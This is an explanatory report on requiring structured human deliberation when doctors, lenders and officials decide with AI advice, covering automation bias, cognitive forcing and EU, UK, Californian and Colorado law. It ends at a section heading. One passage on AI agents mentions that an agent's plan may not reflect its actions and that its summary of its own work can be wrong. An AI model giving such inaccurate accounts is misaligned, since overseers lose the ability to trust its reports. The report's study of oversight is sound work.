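# Requiring structured deliberation when people decide with AI in medicine, finance and law: design and evidence

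## What a deliberation requirement is and what it is meant to prevent

A deliberation requirement is a rule that a named person must carry out a specified piece of reasoning at a specified point before a decision takes effect. It applies to people such as doctors, loan officers and judges who decide with advice from artificial intelligence (AI). They still make the final decision, and the rule is meant to make sure they think about the case first.

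Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has built something close to a deliberation requirement into its patient records. Whenever a clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes so far to a large language model, which rates them green, yellow or red. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell on the screen that the clinician may ignore. Red, for safety-critical problems such as missing vital signs, opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a red alert that helped a clinician spot and remove an unnecessary antibiotic prescription.

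The clinician has to look at the pop-up and click, but does not have to reason. The pop-up would become a full deliberation requirement if the clinician had to write why the antibiotic should stand, or name another diagnosis that fits the symptoms, before continuing.

### The five parts of a requirement

Anyone who writes or audits such a rule can take it apart in the same way.

| Part | What the rule has to settle | Penda's red alert |
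|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that makes the step compulsory | The model rates a problem as safety-critical |
| Person | Who must carry out the step | The clinician treating the patient |
| Step | The reasoning that person must do | View and acknowledge; no reasoning demanded |
| Record | What remains as evidence of the step | The software registers the acknowledgement |
| Check | How someone else finds out whether the step was real | For an earlier version, staff audited 100 visits, mainly to grade the AI's advice |

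The trigger has to fire at a decision point, a moment when the outcome can still change and someone is answerable for it. Penda first tried running the model when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. Korom and colleagues report that, although the decision could still formally be changed, the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient by then and found it uncomfortable to take them back. Penda moved the trigger earlier and also limited how often it fired, since clinicians may start to ignore alerts that appear too often.

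Naming a person to oversee an AI system is of little use if that person is penalized for disagreeing with it. One oversight principle in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is that where an employer measures throughput, overriding the system (making a decision that departs from its recommendation) should not harm a person's career.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) requires the record to give the reasoning as it occurred, not a summary written afterwards. A later summary shows that a decision is defensible, but not that anyone weighed the case at the time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, calls for set thresholds for intervention, which correspond to the trigger, and for documentation, which corresponds to the record. An auditor could find both in order and still not know whether the person had thought about the case, so a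 rule needs a separate check for that.

### How it differs from human presence, explanation and appeal

Many policies promise a "human in the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace this metaphor with a causal test, which is whether the decision would still be made if the human did nothing. If it would not, as when a system waits for approval, the human is a gate. If it would, and the human can only stop or change it, as when a system allows a short time for a veto and then proceeds, the human is a switch. A deliberation requirement needs a gate, because a switch lets the decision go ahead even if the person skips the reasoning.

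Requiring a person's approval does not ensure that they deliberate. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, so they ask separately whether the person forms a judgment independently of the machine or through it. Two officials with identical powers to approve can differ completely in this respect. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that diagnostic systems must be designed to keep the human actively involved, because including a human in the workflow does not ensure this by itself.

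A duty to explain the AI's output also differs from a deliberation requirement, because it falls on the system and leaves the person free to ignore the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that most designers of explainable AI assume users will study each explanation and so notice faulty reasoning. People prefer to avoid that effort. They tend to form a general opinion of the AI's competence instead, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that opinion.

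To count, a review must happen before the decision takes effect, however many hours that takes. An office that holds back a day's decisions until someone has reviewed the batch meets this condition. A weekly audit of letters already sent does not, because it can improve only next week's letters. Review after a complaint also comes too late, and it reaches only those who complain. European law contains duties of more than one of these kinds, and an organisation may meet one while failing another.

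### Automation bias, overreliance and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people discount information that contradicts the machine. The idea comes from cockpit research. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, even though their other instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

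That was an error of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction. *Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, also describes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it. In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students did a simplified flying task, some with an automated aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed nearly four of them, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Yet students with the aid scored better over the whole task, so taking it away would have reduced accuracy. Omission errors also matter for deciding when to require deliberation, because a step that begins only when the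 AI raises an alert can't help when the AI fails to raise one.

An auditor can measure overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong outputs that a person accepts. Suppose an AI errs in 20 of 200 loan files, and an officer accepts all 180 correct recommendations and 15 of the wrong ones. The officer has agreed with the AI 97.5% of the time, which might be appropriate with a good system. The more worrying figure is the overreliance rate, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, use a stricter measure, counting only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. This excludes cases that the person would have got wrong anyway.

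People accept wrong outputs for different reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues use the term weak automation bias when someone never consults easily available contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when someone knows the evidence and defers anyway. In their example of the strong form, software classes a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees its irregular, spiky edges, knows that the patient smoked heavily, and judges that it is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the software seems the higher authority. Telling this radiologist to look at the scan again would help little, because the radiologist has already seen the evidence. Having to record an independent opinion might help more. Errors caused by an impossible workload are not automation bias, and no reasoning step will prevent them unless the employer also provides time for it.

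Anchoring is a related pull, in which the first piece of information a person receives gets too much weight. Researchers often put a number on the pull of advice with a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates the share of tumour cells at 40%, sees the AI's figure of 60% and settles on 50%, the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice had no effect, and 1 means that the person adopted it entirely. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards sound, independent advice is generally rational, so a positive weight does not prove error. Nobody can calculate the weight without a record of the initial estimate.

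Some people make the opposite error and reject good automated advice, particularly after seeing the system make a mistake. A deliberation requirement that only made staff more suspicious would replace one kind of error with the other, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of whether it works.

### Why force a pause

The case for requiring deliberation rests on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Fast thinking usually serves experts well, but it can go wrong. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a diabetic patient whose leg is red, warm and painful. These signs fit a skin infection, and a busy doctor may stop there. A doctor who took more time would see that recent surgery and a contraceptive pill on the medication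 list point towards a blood clot. An AI's suggestion can lead people to stop considering alternatives too early in the same way.

Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, proposed that emergency doctors learn to interrupt their own reasoning through metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Some of the strategies are universal, and others guard against a specific error. One of the specific strategies is to look for a second fracture after finding the first on a hand X-ray. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, grouped these strategies with other forcing functions. These range from merely encouraging the better choice to strict measures, such as removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards so that nobody can give one by mistake.

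Checklists, a standard tool in aviation, belong to the same family, and medicine has adopted them in intensive care, surgery and diagnosis. A colleague can see whether a doctor has followed the listed procedures for inserting a catheter, but not whether the doctor seriously considered another disease when making a diagnosis.

Cognitive forcing now usually means a design that makes a person think before accepting an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe such designs as deliberate interruptions that require the user to do some specific reasoning or verification before proceeding. This moves the discipline from the doctor's own habits into the software or the rules. An institution can then enforce it on everyone, including people who see no need for it, but it can directly enforce only an entry on a screen. Unlike removing the potassium, a compulsory question works only if the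 person is paying attention.

The theory also has a weakness, because slow thinking does not catch every error of fast thinking and adds some of its own, as Hartigan and colleagues point out. A doctor who deliberates may talk himself out of a sound judgment and defer to a senior colleague or an outside resource, which could easily be an AI.

### The main forms of the step

In a judge-first order, the person records an unaided judgment before seeing the AI's output. The aim is to prevent anchoring. Croskerry and colleagues mention emergency physicians who do something similar without a computer, leaving the nurse's notes unread until they have assessed the patient. In radiology, "second read" software marks suspicious areas only after the radiologist has looked at the image. In its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration treats the timing of the software's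 output as a factor that may affect how clinicians perform.

People respond to set prompts while they are forming a judgment or just before they make it final. The prompts may ask which alternative the person has ruled out, what evidence counts against the AI's answer, or what the AI could not have known. A checklist is one way to deliver them. Another is the time-out, a required pause at a fixed moment that must include set questions, which people usually answer aloud or in writing. Buçinca and colleagues treat making people wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion as a form of cognitive forcing, but a wait without questions would not satisfy a rule that demands a specified piece of reasoning, because people can spend it thinking about something else.

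A requirement to give written reasons makes people explain why their decision is right, so that someone else can read and dispute the explanation. Expecting this scrutiny is meant to make them think harder before they decide. The effect depends largely on who has to write. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that if staff must justify only their departures from the system's recommendation, disagreement becomes burdensome and the AI's answer becomes the default. Such a rule can strengthen the bias toward accepting the AI's answer, which it was meant to weaken.

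### Two ways to fail

A person can complete a deliberation step properly without improving the decision. A loan officer might name an alternative, weigh it honestly and still approve an application that should have been rejected, perhaps because the prompt addressed the wrong issue or the officer didn't know enough to answer it. In that case, it makes sense to change the step, move it to another point in the process, or give it to someone better qualified.

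Deliberation can also turn into box-ticking, where people record a step they skipped or did without thought. For example, a nurse may fill in the time-out form after the operation, or the same sentence of reasons may appear in 300 files. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that compulsory reflection may become procedural compliance, and see the same risk in checklists, justification protocols and human authorisation generally. Rewriting the questions may help for a while, but the remedy is mostly to change workload, incentives and how the step is checked.

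Both failures leave a complete file and a wrong decision, so error rates cannot distinguish them. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, counted diagnostic errors in a randomised trial and also had 20 doctors think aloud, to learn how such a tool might produce any effect. An organisation that sees only its own completed forms cannot tell which failure has occurred, and may spend years redesigning a step that nobody carries out.

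## What current law requires of people who decide with AI

The general laws on AI and data protection mostly regulate who reviews an AI's output, and leave the reviewer's reasoning to the employer. They share the idea of meaningful human review, in which the reviewer must have the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. Only a few provisions also specify what the reviewer must do. The European Union (EU) requires two people to check a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it. California counts a person as involved only if that person analyses the output along with other relevant information, and Colorado requires reviewers to consider the underlying evidence. Sector-specific rules, such as those for lenders and insurers' medical reviewers, apply in addition to these laws.

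The laws also differ in the legal effect of human review. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight. In European, British and Californian data protection law, human review mainly serves to exempt a decision from the strictest rules, which cover only decisions made without real human involvement. Organisations therefore have a reason to describe a review as real whether or not it was.

| Law | Trigger | Person | Step | Record | Who can investigate |
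|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use of the system | Staff with competence, training, authority and support | None prescribed | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Market surveillance authorities |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | A match, before anyone acts on it | Two competent people | Verify the match separately | Logs that identify both people | Market surveillance authorities |
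| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Someone acting for the organisation | "Human intervention" on request | General duty to show compliance | Data protection authorities, courts |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Someone acting for the organisation | "Human intervention" on request | General duty to show compliance | Information regulator, courts |
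| California's privacy regulations | A significant decision that uses the output | Someone able to interpret the output and change the decision | Analyse the output and other relevant information, or the full rules apply | None for the reasoning itself | State privacy agency, attorney general |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | An adverse outcome, followed by a request | A trained reviewer with authority to override | Consider primary evidence and do not default to the output | Compliance records, for three years | Attorney general |

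None of these laws requires a test of whether the reviewer thought about the case, so an organisation can comply without ever running one. A regulator could run such a test, for instance by asking for seeded cases (test files with a known error, placed in the normal workload).

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment, deciding on public benefits and helping judges research facts and law. AI in many medical devices is subject to the same duties through product safety law.

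Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. These requirements concern what people are able to do, so a lender whose officers could override every score but have never done so may still satisfy Article 14. Being aware of automation bias is also weak protection against it, as the students in Skitka's flying experiment showed.

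Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not specify when these people must review the system's output or what questions they must answer. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs, but these mainly record what the software did. An auditor might learn from them when a loan officer received a score, but not what the officer thought of it.

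A reasoning step can still become compulsory through the instructions for use. The provider must describe the oversight measures in these instructions, including any that the deployer should carry out, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow them. If the maker of a lung-scan system wrote that radiologists must record a finding before opening the software's result, a hospital that skipped this step would breach Article 26. Providers have little commercial reason to volunteer such a step, since it makes their product slower to use, so a hospital that wants one would do better to negotiate it when buying the system.

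The Act comes closest to a full deliberation requirement in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule specifies when the check must happen and who must do it, and the system's logs must identify those people. Under the Act's preamble, one of these people may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record the checks.

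The word "separately" prevents one verifier from simply countersigning the other's conclusion, but both can still anchor on the machine's. They start from the candidate that the software proposed, and the Act does not require them to describe the face in the footage first or to look for features that do not fit. Under a large exception, EU or national law may also drop the second verifier in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where much of this technology is used, if the requirement is considered disproportionate.

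None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

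Article 22 of the GDPR does not define human intervention. The EU's data protection authorities tried to clarify the term in joint guidelines in 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This last point is a modest requirement for how the reviewer reasons, but it appears only in guidance, so an organisation can dispute it in court.

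Companies could try to get around the word "solely" by having one company compute a score and another company's employee approve the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reference agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA refused to reveal the weighting and argued that it only supplied information, while the lender made the decision. On that view, nobody owed the applicant Article 22's protection in full, because the agency made no decision and the lender's decision was not automated.

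The Court held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The classification therefore depends on how much the score influences the lender's decision in practice, not just on whether an employee signs it.

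The judgment sets no threshold for how much reliance is too strong, and the rate at which officers agree with the score cannot be used to set one. A lender might refuse 98 of 100 low-scoring applicants because its officers copy the score, or because the score is good and careful officers usually reach the same answer. To prove careful review, a lender would need evidence from before the officer saw the score, such as a time-stamped provisional assessment. Article 22 does not require this evidence, but SCHUFA gives lenders and their suppliers a reason to create it.

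### The United Kingdom

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Parliament thus put into statute the principle, previously found only in guidance, that token human involvement does not count.

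The same reform made automation easier by letting organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The older, stricter approach still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The articles do not specify what a person must do to be meaningfully involved, although ministers may make regulations on this.

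Organisations depend on the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, for detail. It issued draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. In its earlier guidance on AI, the ICO had already advised that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take account of further factors, rather than apply the recommendation routinely. An employer could easily turn these steps into prompts on a form.

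Public bodies in the UK also have an older duty that applies whether or not they use computers. In a 1976 case about school reorganisation in Tameside, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself "the right question" and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lawyers now call this the Tameside duty of inquiry. An official who denies a benefit based on a risk score may have asked only whether the score was high, when the legal question was whether the claimant qualified.

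Tameside comes nearer than any other general British rule to prescribing reasoning, because it concerns what the decision-maker asked and found out. But courts apply it only after a decision has been made, and only if someone can bring a claim for judicial review. They leave the extent of the inquiry largely to the public body, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it had enough information. The rule does not generally cover private lenders and clinics.

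Having a person check an AI system's output may not be enough to meet a public body's duties under equality law. South Wales Police used live facial recognition, with an officer looking at each match before anyone acted on it. The force relied partly on this safeguard when Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force still had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, and observed that people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify faces.

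### California's three-part test

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), to count as human involvement, a reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the power to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

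The second of those elements is a reasoning step that the reviewer must take before the decision. For example, a system that gives a letting agent a tenant score falls outside the regulations if the agent also reads the application and references, understands what the score measures and may approve the tenant regardless of the score. If the agent understands the score and may overrule it but reads nothing else, the regulations apply. The business must then give notice in advance and usually offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

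California therefore offers an incentive to deliberate, where another law might impose a duty. But deliberation is hard to verify, because an agent who read the references and one who ignored them both leave only an approval or a refusal on the system, and the three-part test does not require a written record of the analysis. The regulations also exclude many organisations. Zweifel-Keegan notes that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or handling the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households.

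### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's law has no such size threshold and is based on less trust in human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision about someone's credit, job, home, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

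The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026 that reverse the burden of proof. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central provision, Rule 6.2. An output about a person, such as a rank, score or recommendation, is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the organisation reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Once a recruiter has seen an applicant's score, the employer has to show that the score did not materially influence the decision.

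The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. That person should have carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output". The evidence can also show that the person had the time reasonably necessary for this review, the authority to do it and expertise in the subject. In a worked example in the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager simply hires the first name on a ranked list, the employer has no such evidence.

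This law comes closer than the other data protection laws to making an organisation prove that someone deliberated, but it does not prescribe whether that person should form a view before or after seeing the AI's output. A manager who ranks the candidates before opening the scores has still seen them during the decision, so the presumption applies to that manager as well. But dated notes from before the scores appeared would be far better evidence of independent review than a statement written months later. Good notes may take an employer's tool outside the law's scope altogether. The rejected candidate then loses the notice and the right to review that the law would have provided, and has to rely on a process that nobody outside the company has examined.

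Earlier versions of the presumption depended on agreement between the person and the machine. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) reported this condition in the August draft, and it was still there in October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the test confused correlation with causation, since it would catch a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as a good tool. The Chamber argued that the rule would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive to review anything.

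The Chamber was right that agreement does not prove influence. But only the employer can record what the person thought before seeing the output, which is a fair reason to make the employer produce that evidence. The adopted rule drops the condition, but not as the Chamber wanted, because it now presumes influence whether or not the person agreed with the output. The employer can offer evidence to rebut that presumption, including a decision that departs from the output.

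A record of overrides may not show that staff judge independently. A manager can override a score for a bad reason, and an employer could collect a few harmless overrides to make its staff look independent. The notes on what else the manager examined are better evidence.

### What a Colorado reviewer has to do

The presumption concerns the original decision, while the Colorado General Assembly's definition of meaningful human review applies to the review a person may request after an adverse outcome. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, training, and enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors. The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output".

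An auditor can look for signs that a reviewer considered the evidence by comparing the file with the reviewer's account of it. In any single case, it is harder to establish that the reviewer did not default to the AI's output, because a reviewer who confirms a refusal after an hour with the documents gives the same answer as one who confirms it after ten seconds.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have required organisations to keep records of the reviewer's identity and training, timestamps, the evidence available and a written justification. The reply to the consumer would have had to give reasons specific to that evidence, not just describe the system's general logic. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, and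 management could not steer or punish the reviewer. These requirements are concrete enough for an organisation to copy, whatever the law in its own state or country.

Two examples in the same draft differ in what the reviewer must examine. In one, a property company declines to renew a lease because its software has counted violations of the rental agreement. The tenant points out that an investigation cleared them of some of these violations. The software has no information about the investigation, so running it again would be useless and the reviewer must look at the tenant's evidence. In the other, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer may stop after confirming that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold.

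The store-card reviewer checked the machine but did not reconsider the customer. That might be sensible for a small credit line with a fixed cut-off, but it fits poorly with a statute whose definition includes considering primary evidence. Such a check would also miss a badly chosen threshold. Elsewhere, the draft treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review, which has the same defect as counting overrides.

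Staney reports that under the adopted rules, an organisation must acknowledge a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review. The August draft set the same deadlines but worded the ban as one on ADMT, which the statute defines to exclude tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. A chatbot that condenses a 60-page file for the reviewer may therefore be allowed, although what it leaves out could affect the result.

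Even a demanding review of this kind is still an appeal, and the statute grants it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft required the organisation to prove that a review was unreasonable, given the harm, the cost and its own size. It presumed a review was reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need such as housing. It also suspended the adverse outcome during the review where possible. Suspension is valuable because it lets the reviewer decide before the tenant has had to move out.

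The Chamber considered the October version of the review rule too prescriptive. Crenshaw wrote that the statute requires only a trained individual with authority to override. That summary omits the duty to consider evidence and the ban on defaulting to the output, the parts of the definition that concern reasoning. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, instead urged the state to strengthen its rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing.

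The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its practical force is uncertain. According to Staney, a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, organisations have 60 days to correct a violation, and rejected applicants gain no new right to sue.

### Whether reviewers can do the task

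All of these laws assume that a suitable person in the right position will catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and some required meaningful human input.

Green's empirical argument is that people do not reliably supervise algorithms. They defer to wrong outputs, and when they override, they often do so in the wrong cases or in ways that add their own bias. Explanations of the output have not dependably helped. Green's political argument is that policies requiring this supervision also do harm. An agency that wants to adopt a doubtful algorithm can point to the official who will supervise it, which reassures the public. When something goes wrong, that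 official is blamed instead of the people who chose and built the system.

Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would therefore require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to examine the plan and reject it.

Some field evidence shows that people can sometimes tell good AI outputs from bad ones in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report. A technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and other records,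 so they could notice when a score did not fit. The study covered only one agency with experienced staff, and they did not catch every error.

Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person in a decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list others, including slowing a process down, giving the affected person the dignity of a human decision, and making someone accountable. They fault lawmakers for rarely stating which they want. A hearing before a person may be worth having even if the person is no more accurate than the software, but that argument cannot justify a law that promises accuracy.

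In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers may be incompetent or biased. To guard against this, he proposes requiring them to justify their decisions, having them decide collectively, and reviewing their work. Humans would still oversee AI, but oversight would not depend on trusting any one person. The EU's use of two verifiers follows the same logic.

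Green's critique applies most strongly to provisions like Article 14, which require that people be able to oversee a system but provide no way to find out whether they do. It applies less to a specified step that an organisation has tested on its own staff with known errors, because Green asks for that kind of evidence. The Allegheny result also suggests testing whether reviewers have independent information that helps them notice errors. The Allegheny staff had information about the family that did not come from the score, and a reviewer who sees only the output and a box to tick has no comparable way to notice that the output is wrong.

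## Choosing the decision points

Even a well-informed reviewer may get a case too late to affect the outcome. Anyone writing a deliberation requirement therefore has to identify when the outcome can still change, and then choose which cases deserve a reviewer's time at that point.

### Finding where the outcome is settled

The final human sign-off often comes well after the real decision. Suppose software ranks 400 job applicants and a recruiter interviews the top 20. A rule requiring the recruiter to write reasons after each interview covers only those 20. The decision point for the other 380 was the cut-off, and nobody looked at their files. Something similar happens when a search tool picks the documents a lawyer will read before advising on a settlement, or when software sorts a radiologist's list so that one patient's scan waits until morning. In lending, the SCHUFA judgment dealt with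 a score that had largely determined the outcome before the bank's employee saw it.

One way to find where a decision is made is to work backwards from the outcome and check how often people who did badly at each earlier step still got the better result. If nobody ranked below 20th got an interview last year, applicants are being rejected at the ranking, whatever the official process is. The reasoning step should then happen at the ranking, with someone justifying the cut-off before the software applies it and reading some files from below it before the rejections go out.

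A step can also come too early. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those cases, they answered that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible things to do before changing a prescription, which suggests that the alert often appeared before the doctor was ready to decide, though some doctors may have clicked whatever was convenient.

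Other alerts reach the wrong people, or reach people at the wrong stage of their work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that tells doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It fires if they open the task before the pharmacists have finished their part. Another, meant to help nurses identify suicidal patients, fires after the nurse has completed the suicide assessment.

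AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make the decision point harder to find. An agent that handles a loan application might choose which documents to request, obtain a score and draft the refusal. By the time an officer sees the draft, the choice of documents may have settled the outcome. Asking the officer to approve every step does not solve this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper also cites evidence that experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, so approval of a plan may reveal little about the actions that follow.

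Mitchell and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval, when to ask for it, and how much work each approval should cover. An agent could finish a logical piece of work and present all its changes together, but stop before any consequential action. It would make sense for the loan agent to stop after gathering the evidence and again before sending the letter. The officer also needs access to the documents themselves, because an agent's summary of its own work can be wrong.

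Not every decision point needs deliberation. The Australian government's guidance on *Accountability* asks agencies to consider what records they will keep of the decision-maker's reasoning at points "which require discretion and judgment". If the law sets a minimum age of 18 and the applicant is 16, the decision requires no judgment. Someone may still need to check the date of birth, but requiring staff to enter an alternative view on a form would only teach them to write filler.

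### Comparing the triggers

The trigger determines which cases receive the step. Each of the usual choices leaves some errors untouched.

| Trigger | Where it works well | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | Few decisions, each with serious consequences | Attention fades, and reviewers may overturn correct outputs |
| Adverse outcomes only | Wrongful refusals, which harm an identifiable person | Wrongly favourable outcomes, such as a missed cancer |
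| High stakes | Irreversible harm, such as surgery or detention | Small errors that affect many people |
| Low AI confidence | Systems whose confidence predicts their errors | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between person and AI | Cases in which the person has already recorded a view | Mistakes that both make |
| Random sample | Measuring how often the AI and the reviewers are wrong | Most individual errors |

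Colorado's right to review applies when the outcome is adverse. That protects the person with the most reason to complain, but a hospital using the same trigger would review the scans that software marked as suspicious and ignore those it cleared. This trigger also gives busy staff a reason to choose the outcome that avoids extra work. For example, a loan officer who has to complete a form only for refusals may approve some doubtful loans.

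A confidence trigger depends on calibration, meaning that the AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated system gives 75% confidence to 1,000 answers, about 750 of them are correct. An organisation should check calibration on its own cases before relying on it, since a system that is well calibrated on its developer's data may be badly calibrated on a particular clinic's patients. Even a well-calibrated system makes some mistakes with high confidence, and nobody can tell beforehand which answers those are.

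Requiring deliberation only when the person and the AI disagree can be efficient. Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 18% of cases, which will include nine tenths of the AI's mistakes. In the remaining tenth, the doctor makes the same mistake, so deliberation isn't required. Real errors are rarely unrelated, since a blurred scan, for example, is difficult for both, so this rule will usually miss more of the AI's mistakes. It also fails if the doctor sees the AI's answer first and is swayed by it, or agrees just to avoid the paperwork.

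Random sampling prevents few errors directly. If 500 of 10,000 decisions are mistaken, a 5% sample will include only about 25 of them. But random sampling is the only trigger in the table that gives a fair estimate of how often the AI is wrong in cases that nobody otherwise examines. A sensible rule would combine it with a risk-based trigger and use the sample to check whether that trigger selects the cases where the AI is more often wrong.

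### What happens when alerts fire too often

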